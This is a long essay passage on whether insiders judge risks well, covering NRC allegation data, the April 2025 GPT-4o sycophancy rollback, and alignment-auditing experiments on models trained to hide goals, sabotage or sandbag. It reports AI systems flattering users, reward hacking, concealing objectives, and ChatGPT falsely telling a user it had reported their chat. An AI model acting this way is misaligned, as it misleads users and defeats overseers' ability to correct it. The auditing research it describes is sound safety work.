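Lemoine's experience with LaMDA may have made him a worse judge of it. A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, so a user who keeps asking whether it has an inner life gets more and more material about one. The user also learns which questions produce the most striking answers, and will probably ask more of them. Boisjoly's experience with O-rings made him a better judge of the soot on them, which, unlike a chatbot's replies, looked the same whatever he expected.

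The consistency that impressed Lemoine was also weaker evidence than it seemed. He was raising the same subjects with the same trained system, so more similar answers added little to the first few.

People are also quick to assume that fluent language comes from a mind. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements back into questions, and was disturbed by how soon people began to confide in it. But not everyone responds to long exposure as Lemoine did. Google said hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had drawn such sweeping conclusions.

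None of this proves that LaMDA had no experiences, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. Some theories tie consciousness to living bodies, and others to kinds of information processing that a machine could share. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues checked AI systems for features that leading theories treat as signs of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing systems, but no obvious technical barrier to building one.

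Lemoine, who was also a priest, said his view rested on his religious beliefs. In the introduction to *Is LaMDA Sentient?* he and his collaborator asked only that people examine LaMDA's argument for being a person, which was reasonable. The argument failed because its main evidence was LaMDA's own words. Lemoine's job gave him early access to the chatbot, but he could not tell whether those words were true any better than an outsider could have.

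### Famous warnings are a biased sample

Neither these two failed warnings nor Challenger can show how often insiders are right. A warning usually becomes famous because a disaster followed and investigators searched the files for anyone who had predicted it. When a predicted disaster never comes, investigators have no reason to look for the warning. Judging insiders by the famous cases repeats the mistake made on the eve of the Challenger launch, when the participants compared only the flights that had come back damaged.

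The bias also hides some of the best warnings. If an engineer reports a cracked part and the company replaces it, no accident follows and nobody outside the company hears about the warning. A fair estimate needs a list of warnings recorded before anyone knew how they would turn out.

### Allegations at American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps such a list. Anyone can report a problem at a nuclear plant or another site that handles radioactive material, and the agency logs the report, investigates it and records the result. It received 261 of these allegations in 2024, most containing one to three concerns. Over the five years to 2024, it substantiated roughly 22 per cent of concerns about reactors and 47 per cent of those about other users of nuclear material, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. The figures for 2024 alone were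 18 and 39 per cent, with some cases still open.

Under NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016), a concern counts as "substantiated" only if staff have confirmed "an impropriety or inadequacy" in an activity that the agency regulates. If a worker correctly reports that a valve is in an unusual position, but the position breaks no procedure and does not reduce safety, the concern is unsubstantiated. A concern can still be substantiated without any broken rule or immediate danger, as in the manual's example of a small work group whose members have become reluctant to raise safety problems.

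An unsubstantiated concern is not necessarily false. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024) allows staff to close a concern when they have too little information to reach a conclusion. Complaints of retaliation are especially hard to settle. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any it received in 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Among the stronger complaints it had closed, 83 per cent ended because the complainant withdrew.

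Few substantiated allegations seem to reveal a serious problem. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* lists 32 allegations about operating reactors between January 2020 and November 2024 that led to violations, orders or similar action. The agency received at least 170 allegations of all kinds in each of those years. The share can be much higher at a troubled plant. At San Onofre in California, the NRC substantiated 28 allegations from 2010 and imposed sanctions over 14 of them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*.

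These are the best figures available on how warnings turn out, but they measure something slightly different from engineers' ability to recognise a dangerous machine. The largest categories of reactor concerns in 2024 were retaliation, deliberate or careless rule-breaking, and workplaces where people were afraid to speak up. Some reports came from the public, including shoppers who had noticed radioactive products for sale online. The NRC does not publish separate success rates for insiders and outsiders, so its figures cannot show which group is right more often.

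### What one warning is worth

A warning can be probably wrong and still deserve an investigation. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 5 per cent of projects have a grave flaw, and that staff warn of one in 60 per cent of the flawed projects and 10 per cent of the sound ones. Among 1,000 projects, the results would be:

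| | Staff warn | Staff do not warn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave flaw | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No grave flaw | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Staff give 125 warnings, of which 30 are right. As a formula:

*P*(flaw | warning) = (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.24

A warning therefore raises the chance of a grave flaw from 5 to 24 per cent. (The similarity to the NRC's 22 per cent is a coincidence.) Staff are six times as likely to warn about a flawed project as about a sound one, but sound projects are so much more common that about three-quarters of the warnings are false.

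Now suppose that an inspection costs $1 million and always finds the flaw, and that missing the flaw would cost $10 million. Without a warning, an inspection prevents $500,000 in losses on average, which is less than it costs. After a warning, it prevents $2.4 million on average. The company should therefore inspect after every warning, but should expect most of these inspections to find nothing. An employee whose warning leads to a fruitless inspection has not necessarily shown poor judgement.

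Silence is only mildly reassuring in this example, because 20 of the 875 projects that nobody warns about, or about 2.3 per cent, have a grave flaw. The chance that a warning is correct also depends heavily on how often staff raise false alarms. If staff caught every flaw but still warned about 10 per cent of sound projects, that chance would be 34 per cent. If they still missed 40 per cent of the flaws but raised half as many false alarms, it would be 39 per cent.

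### When a second person warns

A second warning can add as much evidence as the first or almost none. Suppose another employee examines each project separately and is right and wrong at the same rates as the first. Among projects that already have a warning, this employee would on average warn about 18 of the 30 flawed ones and 9.5 of the 95 sound ones. The chance of a flaw after two warnings is therefore 18 out of 27.5, or about 65 per cent. A third independent warning would raise it to about 92 per cent.

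But the second employee may trust the first. Suppose she repeats her colleague's warning 95 per cent of the time when the project is flawed and 90 per cent of the time when it is sound. The chance of a flaw then rises only from 24 to 25 per cent. She may be sincere, but her warning adds almost no information because she would probably have given it even if the project were sound. Likewise, when hundreds of AI staff sign one letter, the number of names matters less than how many signers reached their view from separate evidence.

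Investigators can often tell whether two warnings are independent by asking each person what they saw and whether they had already heard the other's opinion. Two engineers who ran different tests provide more evidence than two who read the same report. Specific warnings are easier to check for independence because they include their evidence.

It is also a mistake to assume that a new warning repeats an old one. In its *Letter to NRC's Lisamarie Jarriel*, the watchdog group POGO complained that the NRC had used earlier unsubstantiated allegations to discredit new ones, even when the person making the new allegation had information the earlier investigation had not covered.

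At the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida, the NRC investigated complaints rather than only counting them. Allegations from people at the site rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024. They included ten concerns that workers felt discouraged from raising safety problems, which could have reflected ten separate experiences or one grievance that had spread among colleagues. Inspectors interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns with their superiors.

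## The flattering version of ChatGPT, April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used by default. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt before the release that something was off, but the measurements looked good and the company went ahead.

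Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what pleases them whether or not it is true or good for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, reports that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

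### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI makes such updates by training an existing model further. The model first learns to imitate good answers from people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Separate signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

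The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

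An invented example shows how a change of weighting can do this. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody wants that.

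### What the release tests measured

OpenAI ran its usual checks before the release. The model generally did well on automated evaluations, which used fixed sets of questions to test its personality and its ability in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and some of the company's researchers were studying related problems.

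The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. But the test was poorly suited to finding the fault. Training had rewarded the model partly for pleasing users, and the test measured whether users were pleased, so a model that had learned to flatter could be expected to do well.

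Finally, expert testers spent time talking to the model. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks", and the people who run them are experienced model designers who know the company's rules well. Some said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update and later wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call."

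Users complained almost at once. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Outsiders with no access to the training data or test results had recognised the problem within two days by using ChatGPT.

### What the testers had said

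A later *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), makes the testers' objection look more definite. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update, and the one that did best in the A/B test became known as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily, which had become an important measure of success at OpenAI.

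A team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. A member told the reporters that HH had seemed off to the team because it did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI, however, wrote that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the team used the word "sycophancy" among themselves but not in their formal feedback. The wording matters because a manager could quickly check a report that the model "praises everything" but would have little to investigate in a report that "it feels off."

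### Turning an impression into a test

The episode is an unusually clear example of tacit knowledge about an opaque system. The engineers knew which training signals they had changed, but could not work out from them how the finished model would behave. The testers knew from long practice how ChatGPT normally answered and could tell that this version was different. The automated scores did not show the difference, and OpenAI later conceded that the testers' impressions had pointed to a blind spot in its measurements.

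Blake Lemoine's belief about LaMDA also came from long conversations with a chatbot, but his claim was about its inner experience, for which no accepted test existed. The OpenAI testers were commenting on how a model behaved, which others could have checked by, for example, giving the old and new versions the same hundred bad business plans and counting how many each one praised. Anthropic, a rival company, had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

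OpenAI's managers were therefore in a better position than Thiokol's, whose engineers were asked the night before a launch for proof they didn't have. OpenAI could have delayed the update while someone wrote the missing test. The testers' unease was useful even if it didn't settle the decision, because it showed what to test next.

It is harder to judge how much trust such impressions deserve in general. OpenAI did not publish how often its testers had disliked versions that turned out to be fine. It had also released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, too few for a convincing track record.

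The testers' sense of what was normal may also have shifted. The late-March version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Anyone comparing HH with GG would have been using an already flattering model as the baseline, much as NASA's engineers judged each damaged seal against earlier damaged ones.

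### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and let some volunteers try updates early. It also said it would treat problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions even when measures such as A/B tests looked good.

There is evidence that OpenAI kept part of this promise. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. That October, the company added emotional reliance on ChatGPT and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the charity Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o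 at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

The commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in the same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

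In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and one of whether it reported its actions. This shows that bad behaviour can now stop a launch at OpenAI, but not that testers' impressions alone can, because the evaluation results were bad too. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit but argued that a private company should not make such decisions.

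### Whether safety is a property of the model

All these tests examine the model, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think is often the wrong place to look. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that most safety questions can't be answered without knowing who is using a model and for what. A phishing email, for instance, may look like any other message about a deadline, because the malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model never sees. So a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

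If this is right, even builders who knew everything about a model would miss much of the danger. People who were vulnerable to ChatGPT's flattery are a good test of the argument. Praise for a cereal cafe does little harm, but the same tendency to agree can be dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. In May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update, Allan Brooks came to believe over nearly a month of conversations that the fate of the world was in his hands.

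Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that 61 per cent of the patients at one large medical centre with what some people call AI psychosis were having their first psychotic episode. A model designer has no particular reason to know who is close to a first episode or how an unwell person talks, but a psychiatrist does. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians for its October 2025 changes.

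OpenAI's staff had also worried about the wrong feature. After testers became attached to a new humanlike voice in 2024, the company and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The voice made no difference to their mental and social outcomes. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average, though this may be because unhappy people used it more. The researchers could not have learned this by examining the model without studying its users.

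But the argument fits sycophancy less well than it fits phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and they explicitly excluded overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they thought studying models made sense. Trusting a chatbot's praise is closer to that case. Cullen (2024) replied to them in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the way people deploy it.

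OpenAI's comparisons support that middle position. Clinicians found 39 per cent fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health, and 52 per cent fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The kind of conversation was the same for both models, so part of the danger lay in the model. Builders can measure how readily a model agrees with a delusion, but they cannot tell from the model alone how many deluded people will talk to it.

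### What the usage records could show

Companies also hold records of what people say to their models. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this advantage: a company that keeps control of its model can look back over hundreds of requests from one account and learn far more from them than from a single request. Robbie Miller had a similar advantage at Uber, where he had the fleet's accident figures.

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates from these records. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the shares of users into numbers of people, assuming 800 million users a week:

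| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

(The categories overlap, and the message figure for suicide also includes less explicit signs.)

The rates in the table help explain why testing before a release could miss the people most at risk. A tester who read 1,000 randomly chosen messages would have about a one in ten chance of seeing one with possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test on 10,000 people would include about seven users who showed such signs in a week, too few to noticeably change the average.

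The estimates are rough, as OpenAI warned. If its detection system wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, the false alarms alone would equal the estimated share of messages showing psychosis or mania. The figures also don't measure how many of these people ChatGPT harmed, because many would have been unwell anyway. They describe ChatGPT after OpenAI had made it safer, so they are weak evidence about the spring of 2025.

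Later announcements did not update the October shares. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February. At the October rate, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In May the company reported that safe responses in its tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50 per cent. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) attributes such gains to training the model to consider earlier signs of distress, and describes short safety notes that carry over between conversations. OpenAI partly conceded Narayanan and Kapoor's point by giving the model more of the context it had lacked.

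### Records that nobody searched

OpenAI had the records but did not necessarily know what was in them. When it released the April update, its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. Some of the first signs came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received a run of strange emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

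Some staff had seen the danger much earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, became worried about vulnerable people confiding in Replika, a companion app that used the company's technology. When she asked OpenAI's model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She based her warning both on testing the model and on paying attention to the people using it.

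Brooks himself tried to warn the company. ChatGPT told him it had reported their conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had no ability to do. He then wrote to the support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering his transcripts. The team replied by explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and encouraging him to treat its answers critically. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI that January, later went through more than a million words of the conversation with Brooks's permission. He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*).

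Even when staff read the records, they may disagree about what to do. In June 2025 a user described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some saw them as red flags, but managers decided not to contact the police. Months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, The Decoder reported. The employees had information that no outsider had, but they could not tell from it whether the user would act. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* also describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the volume of disturbing material.

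Outsiders can rarely check what a company reports about its users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that independent evaluators have to take the few published usage studies "at face value". Chats are harder to share than test results because they contain details of people's private lives. Adler could examine one case only because Brooks gave him the transcripts. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother* that in October 2026 the journalist Laura Reiley, whose daughter had discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT before her death, urged OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died.

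## Experiments on finding a model's hidden goal

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings. If it worked well enough, anyone with the weights could find a fault like ChatGPT's flattery before users did, and a model's builders would regain some of the advantage a bridge engineer has. At the end of 2026, builders can read parts of a model's internal activity, but not enough to rule out a hidden fault.

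### What builders can read in a trained model

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called developers' ignorance of how their own models work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He hoped for a check-up, like an MRI scan, that would reveal whether a model tended to lie, seek power or misbehave in other ways. He said he would "bet strongly" on having one within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

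Amodei's optimism came from recent progress. While a model processes text, its artificial neurons produce long lists of numbers called activations. Most neurons respond to several unrelated ideas, but a technique called a sparse autoencoder picks out combinations of neurons that each match one idea, such as hesitation. Anthropic had found more than 30 million of these combinations, called features, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the company had probably found 3 per cent of them at most. It had also traced a few short chains of features. When someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas triggered one for Texas, which led the model to answer "Austin".

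Twenty months later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to fully understand a model's mechanisms and now favoured work that could improve safety at once or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It changed direction because a complete account had proved difficult and the company needed quicker answers about why its models had misbehaved, sometimes against real people and systems. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

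Some newer tools turn activations into ordinary sentences. For *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so a description that omits something important should score badly. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this tool picked up signs that the model was treating some situations as tests without saying so in its output.

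A good score does not prove that a description is true. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* states that nobody can check the descriptions directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

The tools matter more as models' written output reveals less about their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. As this happens, people who can only read a model's output lose information that people who can examine its activations may still have.

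### The secret that Anthropic planted

It is hard to measure how well people can find faults in a model because nobody has a full list of the faults to check their answers against. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by planting a fault themselves and asking four teams to find it.

The fault concerned reward models, separate AI models that score answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers wanted a model whose goal was to get high scores from its reward model, whether or not its answers were good, and that would hide this goal. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the training worked.

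The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 quirks of reward models. The documents claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, numbers with needless decimal places, film recommendations and reminders to vote. The researchers then rewarded the model for catering to all but five of the quirks, which they held back to test whether it had learned a general goal or only a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the goal when questioned. One of the invented quirks was that reward models give very low scores to any answer that admits to flaws in training, so hiding the goal was also a way of pursuing it.

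The four teams knew none of this. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages through the ordinary interface and did not find the goal.

The successful teams did not all use the same methods. Some used sparse autoencoders to look for revealing features. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25*, a digest of research papers, reports that one team was not allowed to use them but could search the training data and make the model continue any text. That team wrote the opening of a private note from the model to itself about what not to mention, and the model completed it.

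Afterwards the researchers compared eight techniques, this time knowing the hidden goal. Analysing the training data and examining the model's features worked best, though a keyword search only helped someone who already knew what to search for. They also found two promising tricks that didn't require examining the model's internals. The model had learned not to reveal its goal when speaking as an assistant, so they had it write the user's next message or complete a passage about the assistant in the third person. The first trick revealed something about the quirks in 1.2 per cent of attempts and the second in 11.4 per cent. At those rates, 100 attempts at the first would have about a 70 per cent chance of producing at least one clue, and 20 attempts at the second about 91 per cent.

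A fourth team with slightly more freedom to query the model might therefore have succeeded. Many commercial chat interfaces do not let customers write the start of the model's answer or ask the model to play the user, but a company could allow both without sharing the model's weights.

### Access and authorship

None of the four teams had built the model. The experiments show that people with inside access can find a fault that others built in, which is evidence for the value of access to a model, not of having built it. The makers knew the model's hidden goal only because they had planted it. If the goal had developed by accident, as ChatGPT's flattery did, they would have had to investigate the model much as the teams did.

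The evidence about access is also thin. If access made no difference and one of the four teams had to fail, the team with the least access would still have had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. Investigators vary in skill, as Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, and no team can repeat the game, because it already knows the answer. The three successful teams also had several advantages at once, so their success does not show whether the weights, the training data or the freedom to query the model mattered most.

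Marks and colleagues' model may also differ from a real model with a bad goal. Developers do not normally train a model on thousands of documents that explain the fault an investigator is looking for. Searching the training data works well when the data describe the fault in plain English, but it would be less useful if the fault arose from a combination of harmless-looking examples.

### Automated investigators

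AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps, can play such a game hundreds of times without remembering the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic had an agent investigate the same model using chat, a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The search tool and the interpretability tools were both key to winning. But the researchers had developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so it might do worse on a new one. By May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents that could pass a similar test without the training data, by reading descriptions of the model's activations.

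Results from one model do not always carry over to another. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used Llama 3.3, whose weights are public, to rebuild the model with the hidden goal, and tried both tricks that had worked on the original. Neither worked once they had trained the new model to resist questioning. They did find a feature that became active whenever the model showed one of the quirks, such as adding a country's population in brackets. But they had not assembled new teams, and did not know whether this feature would have led anyone to the goal.

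A much larger test followed in February 2026. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 kinds of behaviour in 56 models, training each behaviour into a model in four different ways. One kind of model favoured Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and another became more and more peppy as a conversation went on. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and the researchers counted the attempt as a success if any of them was right. These were some of the results:

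| Help for the agent besides ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A second AI sets up many chats in which the model writes the user's part | No | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes the openings of many answers | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by another automated investigator | No | 30.9% |
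| Adjusting the model's activations to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked by querying the model. Tools that examined or altered the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to investigate, but they made the agent slightly worse on the models trained most strongly against confessing. No tool raised the success rate on the hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points.

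Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had found the same ranking of methods in a smaller study. They trained models to keep a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender. Making the model finish an answer that someone else had begun was among the best ways to get the secret out. Examining the model's internals also helped, but less.

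This seems to contradict the original game, in which interpretability was one of the most effective methods. One reason may be that the sparse autoencoder in that game had been trained on the secretive model's own documents and activations, while the one in *AuditBench* was a general-purpose tool for Llama 3.3. The *AuditBench* agent also had no access to training data, which the human teams had found very useful. It also often failed to use the evidence it had. In one case the features pointed clearly to competitive programming, where the model cheated by writing the expected test answers into its code, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

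Inside access helps some investigators more than others. A small model from 2025 may fail to use information that a skilled person or a stronger model would use well. The *AuditBench* figures are better evidence of which tools suited that agent than of what a well-equipped human team could find.

There is also reason to distrust the success of simple questioning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar test on models with planted medical biases. The more readily a model stated its bias, the more often an investigator who could only query the model found it, with a correlation of 0.79. If researchers' test models state their faults more readily than real models do, these experiments overstate how well outsiders with ordinary access can find those faults. Lindsey worries that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, a trend that would make the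 overstatement larger.

Inside access does not guarantee success either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute and others. A team with access to the models' internals could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities, and at first suspected every harmless one.

### A human reader and two thousand transcripts

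Anthropic tested its own release checks in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without teaching them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated investigator produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, a researcher who does the same job in the company's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

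The automated investigator's reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had detected the incriminating behaviour of the other two in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it averaged its scores and wrote its summary. Bowman found the evidence by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself.

This is some evidence that hands-on knowledge helps, since a person practiced at reading such transcripts succeeded where the summary scores failed, much as OpenAI's testers had noticed something the company's measurements missed. But his knowledge came from auditing models, not from training these ones, so an experienced auditor from outside the company might have done as well with the same transcripts. The game had only one human player, so it can't show how much his experience mattered. It also can't show whether he would have caught a model that concealed its sabotage.

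### Predicting what training will do

One test of what builders know is whether they can find a fault in a finished model. Another is whether they can predict the fault from the training they chose, and they have a poor record of doing so.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models they had trained to write insecure code also behaved badly when asked about unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Anyone who had read the training examples could have predicted the insecure code, but the examples contained no explicit sign that the bad behaviour would spread to conversations unrelated to programming.

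Miles Wang and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to look inside such models for an explanation. In *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, they concluded that the behaviour depended on features linked to the kind of character the model was adopting. On this account, narrow training can strengthen a character that then appears in other settings. This explanation gives the next builder something to look for, but it came after researchers had discovered the effect by testing the models.

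Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a related effect in training that was closer to a company's normal methods. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks, getting the reward without doing the work, also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outside researchers wanted to know why, but they had neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's training, as they explain in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They also could not tell whether the result applied to other models, so they had to rebuild the experiment with their own training before they could study the effect, which they partly reproduced.

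Even people who deliberately create a fault cannot fully control it. Treutlein and colleagues meant their saboteurs to target Anthropic's work, but the models also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to the company. The two harmless models misbehaved more than the versions of Claude that Anthropic had released, which nobody had intended. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the secretive model, they tried teaching it to please reward models in two ways, by giving it good and bad answers to compare or only good answers to imitate. When they tested both resulting models, only the one trained on comparisons also indulged the five quirks they had held back.

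### What remains of the builder's advantage

Unlike Thiokol's engineers with the O-rings, a model's builders usually cannot explain in advance how it will fail. They chose the architecture, the data and the rewards, but this gives them much less authority when they say a model is dangerous or safe. Most of what helped the investigators in these experiments was access that a company can share: the weights, the training data and permission to query the model in unusual ways. OpenAI gave outside investigators some access of this kind after its agents attacked another company in July 2026.

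Outsiders who have the finished model are still at a disadvantage. Builders can change one part of the training, run it again and see whether the fault disappears, which is the most direct way to find its cause. An outsider would need the whole training process and a lot of computing power to do the same, which the researchers who had to rebuild Anthropic's experiment from scratch lacked.

Builders may also have better ideas about where to look. In *AuditBench*, the agent often had good evidence but could not come up with the right explanation, even though an explanation is easy to check once someone has proposed it. Someone who remembers adding a reward for users' approval has an obvious reason to test for flattery. An outsider could get the same idea from the training records but might have to read many of them first.

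When the *AuditBench* agent received another investigator's summaries, it questioned the models about a third as often, and half the time it used its questions to pursue suspicions raised by the other investigator. It then missed behaviour that it normally found on its own. Builders who are sure they know what their training did could make the same mistake, though an experiment on one small AI model is weak evidence about people.

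A direct test would give a model's trainers and an equally skilled outside team the same access, computing power and time to find an accidental fault in the model. If the trainers found it sooner, that would show that having trained a model helps people find its faults, even when outsiders have the same access. None of these experiments made that comparison.

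## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026

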